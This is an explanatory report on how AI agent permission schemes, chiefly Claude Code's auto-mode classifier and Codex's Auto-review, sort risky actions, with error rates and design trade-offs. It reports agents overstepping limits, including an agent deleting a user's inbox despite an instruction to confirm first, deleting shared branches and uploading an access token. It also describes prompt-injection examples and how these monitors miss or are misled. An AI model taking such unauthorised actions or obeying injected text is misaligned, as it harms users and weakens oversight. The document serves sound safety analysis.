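# How AI agent permission schemes classify risky actions, why they differ, and what the differences cost

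## What a permission scheme has to decide

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, so it can act as well as write text. The tools are ordinary software, such as a mail program, a command line, a payment service or a web browser. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from five countries describe agents as systems that pursue loosely specified goals and are designed to run without continuous human intervention. A permission scheme is a set of rules that determines whether an agent's action runs, waits for a person's approval or is blocked. Vendors, protocol designers, standards bodies and researchers have each written such rules, and their rules sort risky actions into different categories.

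### Between the request and the action

Suppose someone types "tidy my mailbox" to an agent connected to an email account. The model at the core of the agent cannot access the mailbox directly, so it requests actions that other software carries out. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, describes the process. An application gives the model a list of tools and the inputs each one takes. The model replies with a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs, such as the mail search tool with the search term "newsletter". Other software runs the search and returns the results to the model, which makes its next call. This repeats until the model makes no more calls.

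A permission scheme acts after an agent requests a tool call and before the call runs. A checkpoint there can compare the call with a set of rules, then forward it, hold it or refuse it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) built this checkpoint as a proxy, a program that receives every call before the tool does. Some tools, such as web search, can run on Anthropic's servers, and the user's application usually learns of those calls only after they have finished. A checkpoint inside the application is too late to stop them and can control little more than whether the tool is available.

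Typing an instruction to an agent does not create a checkpoint. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment research at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to "Confirm before acting" and then watched it delete her inbox (Fortune, 2026). By Yue's account, recorded in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, the agent lost the instruction when its software condensed a long conversation to fit the model's limited working memory. A rule enforced between the agent and the mail server would still have applied, because it would not have depended on the model's memory.

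In the mailbox job, a permission scheme might let the agent's search run at once because it changes nothing. When the agent requests permanent deletion of 300 newsletters, the scheme could hold the call and show the user a prompt. If one newsletter contains white text on a white background telling AI assistants to forward recent bank statements to an unfamiliar address, and the agent tries to forward them, the scheme could block the request.

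The white text is a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in content an agent reads and meant to redirect it from the user's task. The forwarding would have been exfiltration, the sending of private data somewhere its owner did not want it to go. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes much the same attack on an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot, and calls prompt injection an unsolved weakness of all large language models.

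### Trigger, category, threshold, response

Whoever designs a scheme makes four choices, whether or not the documentation separates them.

The trigger is the condition that makes a scheme examine an action. A scheme can examine every tool call, only calls that change something, or only calls on a list. Any action that doesn't meet the condition runs unexamined, however dangerous it is. For example, if a mailbox scheme examines only deleting and sending, the agent can freely create a filter that archives every future message from the user's bank. Yan's experiment deliberately included such a gap. In it, 113 people without a professional software background supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions. One group controlled the agent through four categories, but five of the 18 actions belonged to none of them and ran automatically.

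Even a scheme that examines every call can miss what several calls do together. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A prompt injection leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. The action is forbidden only because of the file's history, which is not available to a scheme that checks each call in isolation.

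A permission scheme sorts the actions it examines into action categories. Yan's four categories are consequences that a lay person would recognise: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Other designers sort by the tool involved, or by whether a call reads or writes. A scheme can use little information to sort actions. Yan's proxy, for example, uses a language model to label each tool from its name, description and expected inputs when it first discovers the tool, and ignores the details of individual calls. A tool named "modify messages" would have the same label whether the agent used it to mark one newsletter as read or to hide ten thousand messages.

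The threshold is the level of risk at which a scheme moves from one response to a stricter one. A mailbox scheme might let the agent move up to 50 messages to the trash without asking, require it to ask the user before moving more, and bar it from touching a folder of legal correspondence. A scheme can also count uncertainty towards the threshold. Yan's proxy, for example, refers a call to the user whenever the labelling model's confidence in its answer is low. A flat rule also sets a threshold, but a blunt one. If the rule for "delete" is "ask", the user sees the same prompt for deleting an old advertisement as for deleting a decade of family letters.

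The response is what the scheme does after that: allow the action, ask the user, hand the step over to the user, or block it. Handing over means that users perform the step themselves, for instance by typing the password when the mail service requires a new login. Many products offer fewer options. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) found three settings for each permission in the Claude chatbot: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". The designers of the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting agents to tools, recommend that a human always be able to deny a tool call, but they don't prescribe how to ask.

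Two permission schemes that both ask the user for approval can offer quite different protection, depending on what the prompt shows. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers approve or deny actions that an agent proposed, half of which broke the user's stated limits. Volunteers who saw a conventional prompt with a short description approved 66 of 120 forbidden actions. Those who saw the exact inputs of the call approved 52, and those who also saw the user's original instruction and a full log of earlier steps approved 39. A fourth design gave the same facts as the log but stated their combined consequence in a sentence, and its users approved 29. The difference between the last two designs could be chance, but the fall from 66 to 39 is less likely to be.

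### What the categories try to capture

A few properties of actions come up in almost every scheme, under various names.

Reversibility is how fully and how easily someone can undo an action's effects. Software can get rid of a Gmail message by moving it to the trash, which leaves time to recover it, or by deleting it permanently. Google's *Method*, the reference page for the permanent command, warns that the operation "cannot be undone" and recommends the trash instead. Both would look like deletion to someone skimming a prompt. Sending a message is even less reversible in one respect, because no backup can undo what the recipient has learned.

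Blast radius is how many systems, records or people a wrong action can affect. A mistaken reply has a small blast radius if it goes to one colleague and a large one if it goes to a company-wide list. An agent's access determines how large the blast radius can be. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give an email assistant with write access to any inbox as an example of overly broad permission. With that access, an error or attack can affect every mailbox in the organisation instead of just one.

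A trust boundary separates the systems a scheme treats as the user's own from everything else. Forwarding a receipt from a work account to the same person's archive crosses the boundary unless the designer counts both accounts as the user's. The boundary is hard to draw for email because the mailbox belongs to the user, but strangers write most of what arrives in it. Lecture slides from UT Austin therefore put the boundary between untrusted sources, such as an incoming email, and the tools that can change or disclose data.

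A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files and networks an agent's commands can reach. If the agent writes a small program to sort an exported copy of the mailbox, a sandbox can confine that program to one folder with no internet connection, so a prompt injection in the exported mail cannot use the program to send data out. A sandbox does little to prevent deletions in the live account, though, because the messages are on the mail company's servers, and the sandbox has to let an agent that manages them reach those servers.

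### Shared categories, different answers

Three invented schemes show that how a scheme categorizes actions is only loosely connected to how it responds to them. Schemes A and B both sort actions into "delete" and "send", while scheme C sorts them by reversibility.

| Tool call | Scheme A | Scheme B | Scheme C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move 300 newsletters to the trash | delete: ask | delete: allow | reversible: allow |
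| Permanently delete the 300 newsletters | delete: ask | delete: allow | irreversible: ask |
| Reply to the secretary of a chess club | send: ask | send: block | irreversible: ask |

Schemes A and B use the same categories but give different results in every row. Schemes A and C have no categories in common, but both require the agent to ask before the permanent deletion and before the reply. They differ only on the move to the trash.

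Published schemes can require a human check on the same action for different reasons. OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, which covers an early agent that used a web browser, graded actions by their potential harm and how easily someone could reverse the outcome, and on that basis required confirmation before the agent sent an email. Meta's rule calls for supervision, such as human approval, when one session combines untrusted input, private data and the power to change things or communicate with the outside, whether or not email is involved. An assistant that reads a stranger's message and replies from a private mailbox would need a human check under both schemes.

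### Two kinds of error

Any scheme that sorts actions will sort some of them wrongly. Suppose a scheme examines 1,000 tool calls, of which 20 are dangerous and 980 are harmless. Its classifier, the component that does the sorting, blocks 17 of the dangerous calls and lets 3 through. The false-negative rate, the share of dangerous actions that the classifier lets through, is 3 in 20, or 15%. The classifier also blocks 49 harmless calls, so the false-positive rate, the share of harmless actions that it blocks, is 49 in 980, or 5%. Even with a false-positive rate of 5%, about three in four of the 66 blocked calls are harmless, because harmless calls are so much more common than dangerous ones.

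A stricter threshold misses fewer dangerous calls but blocks more harmless ones. Suppose it catches 19 of the 20 dangerous calls but blocks 196 harmless ones. The false-negative rate drops to 5%, the false-positive rate climbs to 20%, and about nine in ten blocks are false alarms. Which setting is better depends on how harmful the missed calls are and how disruptive the interruptions are, and reasonable designers can disagree about both.

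Neither rate includes actions that never met the trigger. If 5 more dangerous calls ran unexamined, the scheme as a whole missed 8 of 25 dangerous calls, or 32%, even though its classifier's miss rate is still 15%.

Asking a person about every action to avoid the classifier's mistakes fails as a default because people stop reading the prompts, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, say users become "OK-button machines", and *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes users who turn approval off to avoid hundreds of prompts a session. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, warn that a run of approvals may also reflect tiredness rather than a stable preference.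 The number of prompts probably matters a good deal. In Yan's experiment, people who had to approve each of 18 actions stopped about 20 percentage points more of the agent's unrequested actions than people who had set rules in advance. Most working agents take more than 18 actions, and vendors now let a second model approve many of them, as Anthropic does in Claude Code, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and OpenAI does in Codex.

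### Do different categories mean different beliefs about danger?

Two schemes may differ because their owners disagree about risk, or because their owners have different circumstances and preferences. Scheme B, for example, may allow deletion because its owner keeps nightly backups, and block sending because the owner doesn't want a machine writing in their name. Michael and Roesner illustrate the general point with a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. The rule is too strict for a traveller who books through a specialist agency and too loose for one who wants the details sent nowhere, even if both agree about how dangerous a leaked passport number is.

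Designers also start with different concerns. In *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, the US standards agency NIST describes a workshop where about 140 experts came up with seven approaches to classifying agents' tools, with considerations including reversibility and access, but did not settle on one. A company whose agent works inside a sandbox has reason to care most about what leaves it, while a company whose agent clicks through shopping sites has reason to list purchases. Their categories would differ even if their engineers agreed on how dangerous each action is. When two schemes treat the same deletion or email differently, their designers may disagree about how dangerous it is, or they may have built for different tools, users and places to put the checkpoint.

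## Claude Code: blocking actions the user did not authorise

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files, runs commands and installs software from a developer's terminal or code editor. According to Anthropic's *How we approach security*, in Manual mode it reads project files freely but asks before it edits one, runs a test or executes a command that could modify the system. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic says that by August the figure was 97%, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

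Auto mode, which Anthropic released that March, uses a second AI model, the classifier, to decide whether to allow an action. Anthropic's internal incident log includes one case where an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on the same code) from a shared server, and another where an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Both agents were trying to help but went further than the user intended, which Anthropic calls overeager behaviour. The classifier is meant to stop this behaviour, as well as honest mistakes about how much an action will affect, prompt injections and a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic tuned it to overeagerness and honest mistakes because it had real examples of those.

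### Which actions reach the classifier

Most actions never reach it. Claude Code sorts them into three tiers, and only the third involves the classifier.

The first tier is a fixed list of tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading files, searching text and navigating code. Users can add rules for actions they always want to allow. When auto mode starts, Claude Code suspends any rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, such as one that permits every shell command (an instruction typed at the command line). In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands, and Anthropic found that many of these rules were that broad. Narrow rules, such as one for a project's test command, stay in force, so some shell commands still run without a classifier check. Anthropic offers a setting that suspends narrow rules too, but it adds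 a short wait to each command.

The second tier is edits to files inside the project, which the classifier also does not check. Anthropic reasons that developers can review these edits through version control, which records successive versions of a project, and that checking each one would slow routine coding. The current documentation makes an exception for files that hold the repository's state or Claude Code's own settings. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 development and operations tasks. They report that 36.8% of the 253 actions that changed something were edits inside the project, so the classifier had no chance to catch mistakes in them.

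Everything else goes to the classifier: the remaining shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools, changes to files elsewhere on the computer, and launches of subagents, which are agents that take on part of a job. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the trigger is instead whether an action needs to leave a sandbox. Claude Code handles a few drastic deletions separately. For example, if the agent tries to delete the user's whole home directory, Claude Code shows a prompt in the terminal and refuses the command unless the user answers within two minutes, according to Anthropic's current documentation.

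### What the classifier can see

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Claude Code removes the agent's commentary and tool results. Removing the commentary prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to make a bad decision, for instance by asserting that the user had implicitly approved a deletion earlier. Prompt injections arrive in tool results, so removing those keeps hostile text away from the classifier. Anthropic gives the example of a file that tells the agent to post secret settings to a web address "for validation". The classifier doesn't receive the file, but it does receive the tool call that would post the secrets to an outside address the user never mentioned. A separate detector scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to anything that looks like an injection.

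Under this design, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123 on a shared cluster, the classifier cannot tell whose job it is or whether the agent looked up the job ID or invented it. Anthropic accepted this drawback after trying alternatives. When the classifier also read the agent's commentary and the tool results, it did worse on overeager actions. When it read only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

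According to Anthropic, the classifier now also receives the project's standing instructions to the agent, and before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether there is any and gives the classifier the result. It also checks whether the destination of a code upload is public, private or trusted.

The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons through the same material and makes the final decision. When a check fails to produce a verdict, Claude Code blocks the action.

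### Block rules, the trust boundary and exceptions

The classifier's instructions are to judge an action by what it would do, whatever the command looks like. In March they contained more than twenty block rules, which Anthropic sorted into four groups.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Destroy or exfiltrate | Overwriting a project's shared history ("force-pushing"), deleting cloud storage in bulk, sending internal data outside |
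| Degrade security posture | Turning off logging, installing a lasting means of access, changing the agent's own permissions |
| Cross trust boundaries | Running code from an outside repository, searching for usable passwords, sending data to a service the user never named |
| Bypass review or affect others | Releasing software to live users, skipping safeguards on shared systems, changing jobs the agent didn't create |

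The first group is mainly about whether an action can be reversed, but much of the rest is about whether the agent had the authority to take it. For example, a developer can restart a colleague's job after an agent cancels it, but the agent still had no authority to cancel it.

The rules depend on what counts as "outside". In March the default trust boundary was the repository the user was working in. Anthropic says the default is now the working directory and the online copies of the repository that were already connected when the session began. The employer's other repositories and storage count as outside until someone lists them as trusted, in ordinary prose. The boundary also depends on the data. A private repository is an acceptable place for confidential material, but being private doesn't make it acceptable for passwords or personal data.

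Allow exceptions cover actions that match a block rule but are normally harmless. One lets the agent install packages that the project already declares as dependencies. Under the March wording, reproduced in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), this exception does not apply if the agent has edited the list of dependencies during the session or picked the package name itself. Other exceptions cover logging in by standard methods and pushing code to the session's working branch.

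These lists change quickly. The March rules blocked the agent from pushing code directly to a project's main branch, because that skips review by colleagues. The current rules allow it by default, though the classifier still checks the content and blocks force-pushing. The documentation now lists more than forty kinds of action that the classifier blocks.

Anthropic divides block rules into hard denies, which nothing the user says can override, and soft denies, which can be overridden by an allow exception or an explicit request for that exact action. Most of the built-in rules are soft denies. For these, the classifier has to recognise that an action is dangerous and then decide whether the user has consented to it.

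### The branches and the script

Two incidents that Anthropic adapted from its log show how these steps fit together.

In one case, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent lists the branches on the shared server, picks out those whose names match a pattern and issues a command to delete them. A shell command that deletes things falls into the third tier, so the classifier reviews it. Deleting branches from the server matches a soft deny in the March rules and no exception applies, so only the user's request could authorise it. The user never said which branches were old and may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The classifier should therefore block the command. A request that named the branches and the server would have authorised the deletion. Anthropic's documentation makes the same distinction between "clean up the repo", which doesn't authorise a force-push,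 and "force-push this branch", which does.

In the other, an agent wants to share a script to get help with debugging, and writes a command to post it to GitHub Gist, a service for publishing snippets of text. The classifier should block the command as exfiltration, because the service lies outside the default trust boundary and the user may consider the script confidential. This holds even though the user trusts the agent with the script and may well want the bug fixed. Since March Anthropic has made exfiltration a hard deny, so a user who wants to make an upload that the classifier labels as exfiltration must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. An organisation that routinely uses such a service can list it as trusted.

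When Claude Code blocks an action, it usually sends the agent a reason and an instruction to look for a safer route. For example, the agent might list the branches and ask which ones to delete. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission. A false positive therefore often leads to one retry without interrupting the user, which is part of why Anthropic can tolerate false positives.

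### How often it was wrong in March

In its evaluation, published on 25 March 2026, Anthropic ran the classifier on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, used to measure how often the classifier blocked harmless work. The second was 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The third was 1,000 artificial attempts to exfiltrate data.

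| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial exfiltration attempts | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Adding the second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but more than doubles the number of dangerous actions that get through. Anthropic chose this trade-off because auto mode is meant to let the agent work unattended.

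The 17% miss rate comes from about nine misses in 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The test could also make the classifier look better than it is. Somebody had noticed all 52 actions, and overeager actions that nobody noticed may be harder to spot. Anthropic also tuned the classifier's first stage on the same set. Still, Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" and says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who reads every prompt carefully.

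### Recognising danger and recognising consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger, such as a force-push, a deletion or a change to infrastructure, but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push that the user never mentioned. Sometimes the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier applied that approval to the new action. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

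Whether an action is dangerous is a separate question from whether the user has authorised it, because the same action can be authorised one day and forbidden the next. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this by keeping an operation such as a refund identical and changing only the evidence of permission, for example by having someone revoke the agent's authority to issue it. A model trained to screen for harmful content allowed all 80 authorised requests and 72 of the 80 unauthorised ones, since the refund was no more harmful without permission. Two other models judged all 160 correctly, so models can evidently recognise consent quite well when it is written down.

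Users of coding agents often don't write down what they are authorising. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three products, including a November version of Claude Code, on tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Some requests didn't make clear whose jobs or files the user meant. Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of the 24 actions that went beyond what the user was entitled to change, and blocked 19 of the 52 that didn't. It blocked unauthorised actions only slightly more often than authorised ones, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

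The researchers then added a sentence to each request saying what the agent could touch, such as only files in the development environment that belonged to a particular person and component. On the same recorded actions, misses fell from 67% to 8% and false blocks from 42% to 2%. (The 67% differs from the 13 in 24 because the classifier's answers varied between runs. In three runs, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions.) When Claude Code repeated the whole tasks with the added sentence, the agent proposed no unauthorised actions, and the share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94%.

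Much of the problem arises before the classifier runs. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the tools had returned, so even a more capable classifier could not have recovered it. The classifier could have blocked every action that rested on a guess, and Anthropic's instructions do tell it to treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised, but that would also block much of the work that users wanted. Yang and colleagues tried a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, which did not solve the problem. Misses fell to 1 in 24, but only because the model declined to give second-stage verdicts and Claude Code treats a missing verdict as a block. False blocks on a separate set of 224 authorised actions rose from 23 to 134.

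The added sentences were a best case, since the researchers wrote them from the answer key. Their tasks were also deliberately ambiguous, as were those of Ji and colleagues, who had found in April that the classifier allowed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions that reached it. Neither study's figure contradicts Anthropic's 17%, which comes from a different mix of work.

Yang and colleagues' results also bear on Anthropic's decision to withhold tool results from the classifier. Using a common checking procedure with several models, they found that tool results didn't reduce misses overall when the request left the scope vague. When the request stated the scope, adding tool results cut misses from 9% to 2%. For cancelled jobs, misses fell from 60% to 4%, because a job number alone doesn't show who owns the job. Withholding tool results protects the classifier from injected text, but it may lead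 to more avoidable misses as users learn to state their limits.

According to Anthropic's current documentation, an approval has to name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force-push would overwrite, and it normally covers one action. A prohibition like "don't push" stays in force until the user lifts it. However, the classifier finds the prohibition by rereading the conversation, so the prohibition can be lost when the software condenses a long session, much as Summer Yue's instruction to OpenClaw was. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to write a deny rule, which Claude Code enforces before it consults the classifier.

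A subagent receives its instructions from another agent, but they appear where the user's message normally would, so any action they include looks as if the user authorised it. The classifier therefore reviews the task before the subagent starts, while it can still compare the task with the user's original request.

### The August default

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. It has since extended the default to interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. Anthropic justified the change by comparing auto mode with how people respond to permission prompts. It had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same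 commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

The gap is too wide to be explained by the testers having no projects of their own at stake. But the experiment measured recognition of danger. When a planted command is clearly dangerous and nobody asked for it, there is little doubt that the user did not consent. The August article gives no new result for real overeager actions, where most of the classifier's errors had been about consent.

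Among real user sessions from May and June that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Users had chosen their own modes, so some of the difference may come from who used each mode and for what.

Anthropic also commissioned outside tests of deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of coding sessions. Anthropic used the results to strengthen the classifier, whose miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs ran 720 prompt injection attempts against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. The classifier may have contributed only a little to that result, because on average only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against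 Anthropic's latest models with permission checks turned off.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepted in August that auto mode beats asking people to click through prompts all day. But he noted that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the injection results. In March he had objected that a defence built on an AI model can give different answers to the same question, as later happened in Yang and colleagues' repeated runs. He prefers a sandbox because its rules are fixed. Claude Code offers one for shell commands, and users can combine it with auto mode.

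## OpenAI Codex: examining actions only when they leave the sandbox

Codex does much the same work as Claude Code, but OpenAI built its permission scheme around a sandbox. Most of the agent's actions run inside it without a check. Codex needs approval mainly when an action would go beyond the sandbox's limits, for instance to reach the internet or change a file elsewhere on the computer. Since April 2026, users have been able to have a second AI agent, the reviewer, decide whether to approve these actions. OpenAI calls this feature Auto-review, and its name in the source code is Guardian.

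### Two settings, and who answers

Users control two things separately, as OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains: what the agent's commands can reach, and when Codex must stop and ask.

| Setting | Option | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox mode | read-only | Codex can read files but needs approval to edit them or run commands |
| Sandbox mode | workspace-write | Codex can also edit files and run routine commands in the project folder |
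| Sandbox mode | danger-full-access | Codex has no file or network limits |
| Approval policy | untrusted | Codex asks before running any command outside a trusted set |
| Approval policy | on-request | Codex asks when it needs to leave the sandbox |
| Approval policy | never | Codex never asks |

The operating system enforces the sandbox, and the limits also apply to any program that a command starts. For a project under version control, Codex recommends workspace-write with on-request approvals. With these settings, commands have no network access and can write only to the project folder and temporary folders. For a folder without version control, Codex recommends read-only mode, presumably because there would be no earlier version to restore.

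According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, some folders inside the project stay read-only even in workspace-write mode, including those that hold Git's version history and Codex's configuration. An agent can therefore rewrite all the source code without asking, but it needs approval to change the history or its own settings.

The two settings can be combined in any way. For example, an automated job that only inspects code can use read-only mode with approvals set to "never", so it cannot change anything or get stuck waiting for an answer. Combining full access with "never" removes both protections, and "--yolo" is one of the command-line flags for this combination.

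Another setting determines whether the user (the default) or Auto-review answers when Codex asks for approval. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox keeps the same limits whoever answers.

OpenAI built Auto-review because frequent approval prompts were leading people to weaken their own protection. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from inside the company, reports that some users switched to full access. A sizeable minority of the users observed had written a rule that let any command beginning with "python" run outside the sandbox, which in effect permits any Python program. One configuration file always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with no sandbox and no approvals.

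### What reaches the reviewer

With Auto-review switched on, the reviewer receives requests that would otherwise have gone to the user:

- shell commands that ask to run outside the sandbox
- network requests that the sandbox or the network rules block
- edits to files outside the folders where Codex may write
- calls to outside tools that need approval, which can depend on the tools' own annotations
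- visits to a new website with Codex's browser tool

Actions that the sandbox permits run without review, and so do commands that a user's rules allow outside it. Codex prompts the user directly before operating another application on the user's screen. If the approval policy is "never", there are no requests to review.

This trigger depends mostly on where an action takes effect and only loosely on how much harm it could do. If an agent overwrites a file containing a day's work that the developer hasn't yet committed to version control, the work may be lost for good, but the edit goes ahead unexamined because the file is in the project folder. If the same agent runs a command to download a public web page, Codex needs approval, even though the download may be harmless.

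Codex has a partial safeguard inside the sandbox. Commands that look dangerous need approval even if the sandbox would contain their effects, unless a rule already covers them. *Add guardian approval MVP (#13692)*, the March 2026 code change that introduced the reviewer, kept this existing check. Because the check covers only the command itself, it can miss an agent destroying a file by editing it or by running a script with a harmless-looking name.

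Claude Code also leaves edits inside the project unchecked, but its classifier examines most shell commands there. OpenAI can leave them unexamined because the sandbox limits the damage they can do, whatever the agent intends. For instance, a command that tries to upload the project's passwords fails because it has no network connection. The sandbox does not limit the damage a command can do to the project's own files.

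Companies can use fixed rules to change what Codex may do without review. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the configuration the company uses for its own staff. Codex can reach approved websites without asking but needs approval for unfamiliar ones. It can never reach pastebin.com, a site for publishing snippets of text. Engineers can also use certain commands outside the sandbox without review, such as those that display proposed code changes. Staff cannot select full access.

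In the cloud version of Codex, OpenAI removes some risks before the agent starts. A setup phase has network access and can use the project's passwords and access keys to install software. Codex then deletes those secrets, so no classifier has to decide whether the agent is leaking them. The agent works offline unless the user turns on internet access.

The add-on *pi-approval-guardian* (mics8128, 2026) adapts OpenAI's reviewer instructions for another coding agent, Pi, and uses OpenAI's reviewing model by default. It has no sandbox to limit what a command can do, so it sends every shell command from the agent for review. The add-on therefore reviews commands that Codex would run in its sandbox without review, even though both reviewers have similar instructions about what counts as dangerous.

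### What the reviewer looks for

OpenAI lists four main kinds of action that Auto-review should block:

- sending private data or credentials to untrusted destinations
- probing for credentials, such as passwords, access tokens and the cookies that keep a browser logged in
- weakening security in a broad or lasting way
- destroying things when there is a significant risk of irreversible damage

Trębacz and colleagues add two more: running untrusted code, and following instructions from untrusted content that conflict with the user's.

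Under an early revision of OpenAI's instructions to the reviewer, an action that left the sandbox was examined but was not considered risky for that reason alone. For example, changing a file outside the project folder did not by itself make an action high risk. Before rating a network request as high risk, the reviewer had to identify what data was leaving. Using a password to log in for a task the user requested did not count as leaking it, but searching a browser profile for saved passwords was high risk.

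These categories overlap heavily with Anthropic's block rules, but Anthropic also has a group for bypassing review or interfering with other people's work, which has no equivalent heading in OpenAI's summary. The reviewer could block a Codex agent's request to cancel a colleague's job only by treating the cancellation as damage, such as a disrupted service, or by objecting that the user never authorised it.

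The reviewer is a Codex agent, and it gets more information than Anthropic's classifier does. It receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and their results, and the exact action that needs approval, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also make read-only checks, such as listing a folder's contents before the agent deletes it, though OpenAI says it rarely does.

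This lets the reviewer find out who owns a job or what a file contains, which Anthropic's classifier often cannot do. Yang and colleagues found that such evidence reduced misses once users had stated the limits of a task. But tool results can also contain prompt injections aimed at the reviewer. In early instructions, OpenAI told the reviewer to treat everything in the transcript as evidence and to ignore any attempt to change its rules. Trębacz and colleagues say testers still found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands.

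OpenAI also tried to stop projects from influencing the reviewer. In the March version, the reviewer ran in a read-only sandbox and did not load the user's or project's command rules. Otherwise, a rule in a downloaded project could have silently approved the reviewer's own commands.

### Risk and authorisation on separate scales

The reviewer rates both how risky an action is and how clearly the user authorised it. *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI* lists the possible ratings. Risk can be low, medium, high or critical, and authorisation can be unknown, low, medium or high. OpenAI's documentation explains how the ratings lead to a decision:

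| Risk | Decision |
|---|---|
| Low or medium | The action can run if the policy allows it |
| High | The action can run only with enough user authorisation and no matching deny rule |
| Critical | The reviewer denies the action |

Codex defines these levels in a policy file in its public source code rather than in the documentation, and companies can replace part of that file. In the early revision, which had no critical level, an action was low risk if it was routine, narrow in scope and consistent with the user's request, such as editing a small local file. An action was high risk if it would probably destroy important data, interrupt a service, change permissions, reveal secrets or send sensitive information to an untrusted outsider. The revision did not define medium risk separately.

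At that stage OpenAI combined danger and consent in a single score from 0 to 100, and Codex approved anything below 80. If the user had explicitly asked for an action, the reviewer was supposed to rate it as low or medium risk. A dangerous deletion the user had requested could therefore get the same rating as a harmless one. With separate scales, the reviewer can record both that an action is dangerous and that the user authorised it.

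Suppose a user tells Codex, "Delete the old-photos storage folder on the server. I've copied everything." Deleting the folder is probably high risk, because it may be impossible to recover, but the reviewer can allow it because the user named both the action and the target. If the user had said only "free up some space", the reviewer should deny the same deletion, because the user would have given little authorisation for it. Similarly, under OpenAI's early instructions, a request for the exact action counted as strong authorisation, but a vague statement of intent could not override clear signs of serious harm.

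According to OpenAI's documentation, the reviewer denies critical actions even when the user has clearly asked for them. This rule applies only while Auto-review is handling approval requests. If a company's settings permit it, a user can go back to approving requests personally or run the command without the agent.

Anthropic's hard deny on exfiltration is an absolute limit on a kind of action, whereas the absolute limit in Codex depends on how severe the risk is. OpenAI's early instructions treated sending private data to an outside service as risky unless the user had explicitly requested that destination or workflow. Codex's reviewer might therefore let a developer post a confidential script to a website they had named, while Claude Code's classifier would block it.

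### After a denial

When the reviewer denies an action, Codex tells the agent why and instructs it not to seek the same result by a workaround. The agent must find a materially safer approach or ask the user. Its turn ends after three denials in a row, or after ten denials in the last fifty reviews of that turn. Trębacz and colleagues say this limit makes it harder for an agent to game the reviewer by trying one request after another.

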